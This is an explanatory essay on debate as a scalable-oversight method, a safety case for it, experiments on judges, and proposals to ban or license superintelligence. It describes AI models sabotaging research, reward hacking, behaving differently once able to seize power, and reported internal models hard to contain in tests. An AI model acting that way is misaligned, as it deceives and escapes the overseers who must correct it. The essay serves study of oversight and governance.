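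The main theorem was wrong when it first appeared because of how stability was defined. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and they are now coauthors. The July 2026 version, which came out about a year after the original, has the corrected definition. The gap in OAEP's proof went unnoticed for much longer than this error did.

### A simpler game

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then found a better protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives Bob two options. He can show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or he can pick one of her statements to pursue. If she relies on 66 of 99 studies and her conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so a random pick finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. If she relies on only 50 of the 99, a single error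 could overturn her conclusion, so Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive.

With five levels, Bob follows a lie to the end in at least one of every 1,024 debates on average. About 4,700 debates would be enough to catch it with 99% certainty, even though the full argument could have 9.5 billion endpoints. Bob doesn't need to know where the flaw is or how Alice plays. On every question, honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, whereas the 2025 theorem was about the average over many questions.

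Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions. Further progress therefore needs a theory of how people judge, which is much harder to state precisely than a theory of circuits. The new protocol still assumes that an honest Alice can find a stable argument and that the person judges the final statement correctly.

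### The safety case

A month before the 2025 protocol appeared, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else would have to be true for debate to make an AI system safe. They imagined an AI model that does AI research for its developer in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for about 12 hours and sends out a paper, and then the developer resets the data centre. The main danger they consider is sabotaged research. Their argument has four claims:

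1. The AI model has learned to play the debate game well. This requires a proof that good players with realistic computing power exist, signs that training has levelled off, and evidence that no much better strategy remains untried. Nobody knows how to get the last of these.
2. Playing well means giving correct answers. Nobody can check this directly for hard questions, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary full debate, in which people judge the end of every possible line of argument. Debate has to reach nearly the same answers as the full debate, and those answers have to be true.
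3. The AI model stays honest in use, because debates about its work, and training on the results, continue.
4. The few errors that remain can't add up to a disaster.

The fourth claim depends on how errors cluster. Suppose a run involves 1,000 actions, one action in 1,000 is bad on average, and serious sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But the same average rate would allow ten bad actions in every tenth run and none in the others. The 2025 theorem limits only the average rate. The newer protocol's guarantee for each question should help, if training gets close to perfect play.

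Like a reduction in cryptography, the safety case replaces an untestable claim with several that people can work on separately. Some are mathematical, some need experiments, and some will always need judgement.

| Kind | What the case needs | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Good debaters with realistic computing power exist | Proved for stable arguments |
| Mathematics | Debate gives nearly the same answers as the full debate | Proved for stable arguments and perfect play |
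| Mathematics | Practical training can find good debaters | Open; known results cover much simpler games |
| Experiment | Training has not missed much better strategies | No reliable test |
| Experiment | Real research questions usually have stable arguments | Buhl and colleagues left the evidence blank |
| Experiment | Human judges, and AI models imitating them, make few systematic errors | Testable in mathematics, but results may not carry over to other subjects |
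| Judgement | The full debate would reach the truth | Plausible, with known exceptions |
| Judgement | The list of dangers is complete, and sabotage takes many bad actions | Depends on experts |

Buhl and colleagues concluded that the argument is not strong with current techniques. It also covers only settings where a few mistakes do little harm, and they doubt this will be true of the most dangerous systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that alignment researchers have mostly presented safety cases as a justification after development, whereas engineers in industries such as aviation use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.

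### Do debates help judges?

The first debate experiment, in 2018, used images rather than language. Two AI agents competed to influence how an image classifier identified a handwritten digit by choosing which pixels to reveal. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI models debate, in ordinary language, questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. But Buhl and colleagues noted in 2025 that these gains had not carried over to judges who could see the same material as the debaters. This matters because an overseer of advanced AI will often be able to read everything and still not understand it.

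*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one AI model, on code and logic problems whose answers a program could check. Debate helped if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked what the critic said. It made no difference with two pairings of AI models, in which the judge did much less checking of its own once a critic had spoken. Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect, so a single critique provided most of the benefit, whereas in theory debate gets its power from many rounds of argument.

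*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a method in which two AI models work through their disagreement together. For one pair of AI models, the weakest judge did 6.3% better with the collaborative method than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. This is some evidence against debate, which is meant for judges much weaker than the debaters.

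*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) accounted for what judges believed before each debate, so that debate would not get credit for answers they already knew. Debate helped human judges, but the results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. The rise was barely statistically significant and the fall narrowly missed significance, so neither is strong evidence alone. The safety case relies on an AI model to imitate human judges, because people are too slow to judge every debate in training, and good results with human judges don't show that the model can replace them.

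Most of these experiments tested whether debate helps a judge, not whether training on debates makes an AI model more honest. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied training and found that, when the rewards came from an AI judge, debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing what its trainers wanted. It leaves tasks whose answers can't be scored automatically to future work, and those are the tasks for which people most need debate.

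### The next results to look for

Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, until he left in 2026. In 2025 the institute's alignment team said it would use safety case sketches to find gaps, then turn as many as possible into well-defined problems for researchers in existing fields. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the fund it launched for such work has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. In February, the government said a second round was due to open, but the institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year.

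The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists ten open problems about debate. Solutions to some would be easy to check. For example, the institute suspects that constructing the estimator in prover-estimator debate must take exponential time, and asks for a proof or a counterexample. Another problem is whether the protocol has the right definition of stability. Somebody has since corrected the definition, but whether it is now right is a matter of opinion. Other problems are to design protocols that restore counterarguments, or that keep debaters from exploiting people's systematic biases. An outsider could check a proof about biases but would still have to decide whether it described real people.

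The October protocol has no estimator, so it avoids the problems about an estimator's computing power. The list of ten problems has no dates, and solving them all would still leave the safety case dependent on the experiments and judgements.

Irving has since co-founded Resolution, a non-profit, with other members of the institute's alignment team. Its founders want theorems that hold under stated assumptions about training, and experiments that bring real training closer to those assumptions. They are not trying to prove guarantees for neural networks. They write that a method like debate is useless if practical training can't reach its safe equilibria. Whether it can is the open mathematical problem in the safety case.

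The prover-estimator theorem suggests that outsiders could monitor Alice's average score. If the arguments are stable, that score reaches a known threshold only when she answers nearly every question correctly. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, the threshold is 1/4,096. The final round alone can be worth up to a full point, so measuring the average precisely enough could take an enormous number of debates. The score is also meaningful only if Bob has learned to respond nearly as well as the theorem shows is possible, and nobody has a reliable test for that.

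## Calls to halt superintelligence: who decides that the science is ready

Researchers who work on debate can list what their safety case still lacks, but no law makes an AI company wait until somebody supplies it. Several proposals since 2025 would change this by banning superintelligence until the science is ready or by making companies get approval for each powerful AI model, and all of them require somebody to judge the science.

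### One sentence, two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), gives the text. The signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the public strongly supports it. They include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and the political opponents Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

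The Statement doesn't specify who decides whether experts broadly agree that the work would be safe. Suppose someone surveys 1,000 experts, half of them employed by AI companies, and 95% of the company staff but only 55% of the others think it would be safe. Overall, 75% agree, which might count as broad agreement. But an observer who distrusts the companies would look only at the others and find them almost evenly split.

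The phrase "will be done safely" also requires experts to predict what people will do. Even if every expert agreed that a safe method existed, many might doubt that the first company to build superintelligence would use it. Experts could probably reach this consensus only about a particular project run by people they trusted.

The Statement and its press release give different definitions of the superintelligence to be banned. The press release defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The Statement's preamble, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans at "essentially all" such tasks. An AI model could meet the press release's definition years before it met the preamble's.

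Public support is easier to measure, because pollsters know how to sample the public. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Since these people were deferring to scientists, their support may follow the experts' consensus. Only 5% favoured the current lack of regulation, and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, took this to mean that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But someone can want regulation and still want their own country to build it first. If a poll could end the prohibition, the people who wrote its questions would have a lot of influence over the result.

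Both conditions are clearly unmet today, but it is much less clear what would meet them. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, complained when the Statement came out that it was too vague to turn into policy. Stuart Russell, who signed it, called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". Safety rules normally specify what an applicant must demonstrate, and the Statement does not. It is reasonable to leave that to whoever drafts the law when writing a sentence to attract signatures.

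### A treaty with exact limits

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) to show what the Statement's prohibition could look like in practice. They expect the prohibition might last for decades.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty bans training any AI model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and any training run above 10^22 needs prior approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so inspectors can enforce both by keeping track of chips. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds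 each year. After four years at that rate, a run at the limit would achieve what takes 81 times as much computation today, so the treaty also bans much research on algorithms.

The conditions for lifting the restrictions are far looser. Scher and colleagues say these may include an alignment field with a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, and an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence. They also suggest strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. An outsider could easily confirm that the project existed, and could check the record if someone listed the problems in advance. The consensus requirement has the same difficulties as the one in the Statement.

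None of these conditions appears in the treaty's articles on amendment and duration. The treaty has no end date, and its Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, can change it only by consensus. A review conference meets every three years. Legally, then, the two governments must agree that the science is ready.

Giving two governments a veto each makes a premature release less likely but an overlong ban more likely. Suppose each government would misjudge a method 20% of the time, whether the method was safe or not. If they judged independently, both would accept an unsafe method only 4% of the time, but at least one would reject a safe method 36% of the time. That seems a sensible trade if a wrong acceptance could kill everyone. But the two governments would probably consult many of the same scientists, and the more their mistakes coincided, the closer the chance of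 both accepting an unsafe method would get to 20%.

The ban could also end for reasons unrelated to safety. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders who fear a secret project might weigh that risk against the risk of leaving the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

### Approving one model at a time

American legislators have mostly avoided the question of when superintelligence would be safe. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports on a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. Under the bill, nobody would have to judge whether the science was ready, but officials would still have to decide which AI models counted as superintelligence.

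The main alternatives would judge AI models individually. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three such bills, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would forbid the release of an advanced AI model without approval. Independent organisations would do the testing.
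- The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before any use, including use inside the company, against standards that the government sets.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also relies on independent testers but sets no binding federal safety standards.

An approval rule is much easier to apply than the Statement, because an official approves or rejects a particular model. But approval shows only that the model met the regulator's chosen standard. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, thinks AI companies should have to show that "they've done their homework". That could mean providing a proof, a safety case or a page of test scores, which offer very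 different amounts of assurance.

It also matters a lot whether developers can release a model before its evaluation is finished. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework in which the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, must evaluate models before release but cannot block them, and developers can go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. Suppose companies had 24 models ready for release each year and CAISI could finish evaluating only eight. The other 16 would be released without a completed evaluation. Under MONITOR, those 16 would have to wait, however safe they were, and the regulator would come under heavy pressure to hurry.

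States could also judge whether the science is ready, because none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. An earlier Senate draft, described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), would have overridden state AI laws.

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models may improve and require a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this authority to ban fully automated AI research. Limiting the pace of improvement doesn't require anyone to decide whether alignment is solved, and it gives researchers more time to work on the problem. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, a long time in this field.

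### Could an official recognise a solution?

Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, doubts that any institution could decide when the science is ready. In 2023 he described three obstacles to making advanced AI safe, one of which is that research on how to aim an AI model also helps people make it more powerful. Someone who works out how a network operates to redirect it will notice where it is inefficient, and other people can fix that at once. Soares expects the big gains in capability to arrive before the big gains in alignment. If he is right, people enforcing a treaty that bans capability research to allow time for alignment research will often struggle to tell the two apart.

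Another obstacle is that officials can't distinguish real solutions from false ones without a mature science. Soares imagines them listening to competing teams. One says its AI model rarely says anything offensive, another that its tests show its model can't yet deceive people, and a third that AI models will solve alignment themselves. The officials have no accepted theory for comparing these claims. The teams have money and status, and it is hard for officials to keep refusing them all when they can't say what is missing.

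A public agency can judge rival proposals well when anyone who breaks one can prove it. NIST mostly did so with post-quantum cryptography, where a critic could prove that a scheme was broken by recovering a secret key. Critics who suspect that an AI model would act against its owners if given the chance usually have no comparable proof.

Soares also described a situation in which officials might cope, because they could plausibly follow the scientists' consensus. Several teams would be able to write small programs by hand that do things only trained networks could do before. They would predict a network's strange failures before anyone found them by trial and error, and they would have competing theories of how larger AI models would behave.

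A consensus that the science is ready is a weaker milestone than the ability to write a program by hand that matches a neural network, or to predict test results in advance. Both abilities can be checked, since a team can compare its program with the network and commit to its predictions before the test. ARC's failure to explain a network with 432 weights suggests that the field is far from having either ability.

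The remaining obstacle is that part of the theory has to work the first time it matters. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky imagine someone who is considering making a colleague dictator of the country and tests him first as mock dictator of a town. The test isn't very informative, because the townspeople can still throw him out. Similarly, researchers can safely test an AI model only while it is too weak to take over, so they need a theory to predict how its behaviour will change once it is strong enough.

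Soares and Yudkowsky compare approving a superintelligence on the basis of a safety theory to approving a very fast spacecraft designed with Newton's laws. Those laws predicted almost everything astronomers could measure, apart from small anomalies such as a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. Yet they predict less than a third of the energy actually needed to reach 90% of the speed of light. A regulator would have had to refuse the launch because of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that a real regulator would have known to do so.

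This is a little unfair to regulators. An official who had never heard of relativity could still refuse because ninety per cent of the speed of light is more than 5,000 times as fast as Mercury moves. NASA's rule that a proven system loses its rating in a new environment follows the same reasoning. The rule is harder to apply to AI because there is no agreed measure of how much a new model differs from those already tested.

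### Warning signs

*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, uses the loss of the submersible Titan to illustrate how people can fail to recognise a warning. Titan took tourists to the wreck of the Titanic. Its owner, OceanGate, fitted the carbon-fibre hull with sensors that were supposed to warn of a failure. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the readings showed a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at OceanGate recognised this as an emergency. The vessel made a few more deep dives without trouble, then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

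Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that a measurement has little use without a theory for identifying dangerous readings. They put AI alignment at the stage of alchemy, when many people had plans for turning lead into gold and none of the plans could work.

The example supports independent approval at least as well as it supports theory. In 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations refused to authorise crewed tests until someone scanned the hull for flaws, and the company fired him. Outside experts also wrote to warn the company. They didn't have a complete theory of carbon-fibre hulls, but they knew enough to object. OceanGate could ignore them because it had chosen not to have an independent body certify the vessel.

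### What only building can teach

The opposing view is that people make technology safe by building it, measuring what goes wrong and correcting it. On this view, the theory can't come first because people can only get the knowledge it requires by building. Mine owners, for example, used steam engines before anyone had discovered thermodynamics.

In the older fields of cryptography and control, the theory that engineers eventually trusted corrected an earlier one that had looked complete on paper. If a ban in 1980 had stopped people from encrypting anything important until experts agreed on the definitions, it would have delayed the experience that taught those experts which definitions they needed.

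Anthropic and OpenAI have both argued that safety research needs experience with real AI systems. Anthropic argued in 2023 that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that researchers would need such systems to study them. In March 2025 OpenAI wrote that it treats safety as a science and learns from releasing systems in stages rather than from theory alone. It had once prepared for a single moment when AI became general, which is partly why it held back GPT-2 in 2019. By 2025 it instead expected a series of gradually better systems, and expected to learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

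Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that alignment was not solved but increasingly looked solvable. Automated tests had found less misbehaviour in successive AI models. He also thinks people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves if they can build an AI model that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to take over the work.

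Scher and colleagues reply that the first such models may be unable to solve the problem quickly, or may not be aligned well enough to try. Soares's point about officials also applies, because someone still has to recognise whether an AI model's proposed solution is real.

Correcting a mistake also requires surviving it. Suppose each generation of AI models has a 30% chance of a serious new failure, and one in ten of those failures is irreparable. The chance of getting through ten generations without an irreparable failure is then 0.97^10, or about 74%. Fixing the repairable failures improves those odds only if it also makes irreparable ones rarer.

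The two sides mostly disagree about whether lessons from one AI model will carry over to the next. They largely will if models improve in small steps and each behaves much like the last, as OpenAI expects. But if a model behaves differently once it really could seize power, the most important lesson will come too late. Nobody has found a test that settles this, because researchers can't observe how a model would behave with that ability before it has it.

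Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some of these employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

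The report suggests that measurement works well enough to worry the people who see the results, but it doesn't yet show that they can correct what they found. It uses "many" without giving a percentage, so it can't establish whether there is a consensus. It does expose a weakness in any law that applies only at release, because staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, which such a law wouldn't cover.

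More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, had already signed a statement on slowing down in July, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. People on both sides could support that, because the ability to slow down is useful whether the missing knowledge comes from theory or from building.

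### Turning "solved" into a question with an answer

The forecasting site Metaculus has asked whether anyone will solve the "control problem" before a weak form of general AI exists. Forecasters can bet on this question only if they agree in advance on a resolution rule, and the difficulty is in defining what counts as a solution.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. A footnote explained that this included convincing the machine learning and safety communities that the problems were solved. The target included no rule for telling when those communities were convinced. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, more than three years before the deadline.

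Another problem with a betting market is that it would understate the risk of extinction, because nobody can collect if everyone is dead. Suppose developers announce a solution, and traders think there is a 90% chance that it works and a 10% chance that it kills everyone. A share that pays $1 if the solution works should cost 90 cents to reflect those odds. But traders will be alive to use their money only if the solution works, so they should be willing to pay almost the full dollar. The price would then imply that the solution is almost certain to work.

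Experts can answer surveys about safety before the outcome is known. In the best-known survey, from 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that outperforms people at every task. That is enough to show there was no consensus on safety then. Showing that a consensus existed would be harder with such a survey, because only about 15% of the invited researchers took part. If 90% of respondents had called superintelligence safe, the share among all those invited could have been anywhere from 13.5% to 98.5%.

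Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. On average, the same researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For a similar-sounding question, about when machines could fully automate every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. A legal condition based on a survey would need a fixed question, and people would fight hard over its wording.

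In 2020 Rohin Shah proposed a more careful measure. He imagined interviewing every top AI researcher once a year. For those whose work related to general AI, he would record whether they understood the safety community's main concerns, and whether they agreed that at least one concern was unsolved and that nobody should build superintelligent AI until it was solved. He asked forecasters for the first year in which at least half of them would both understand and agree.

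Shah's question measures consensus that the science is not ready. A survey could instead measure consensus that it is ready by counting researchers who understand the concerns and think all of them are solved. Suppose that out of 100 researchers, 40 understand the concerns and think some are unsolved, 30 understand them and think all are solved, and 30 don't understand them. Neither of the first two groups reaches half. Under the Statement, the prohibition would stay in force because there is no consensus that superintelligence is safe. Under a rule that allowed a ban only after experts agreed on the danger, development could continue.
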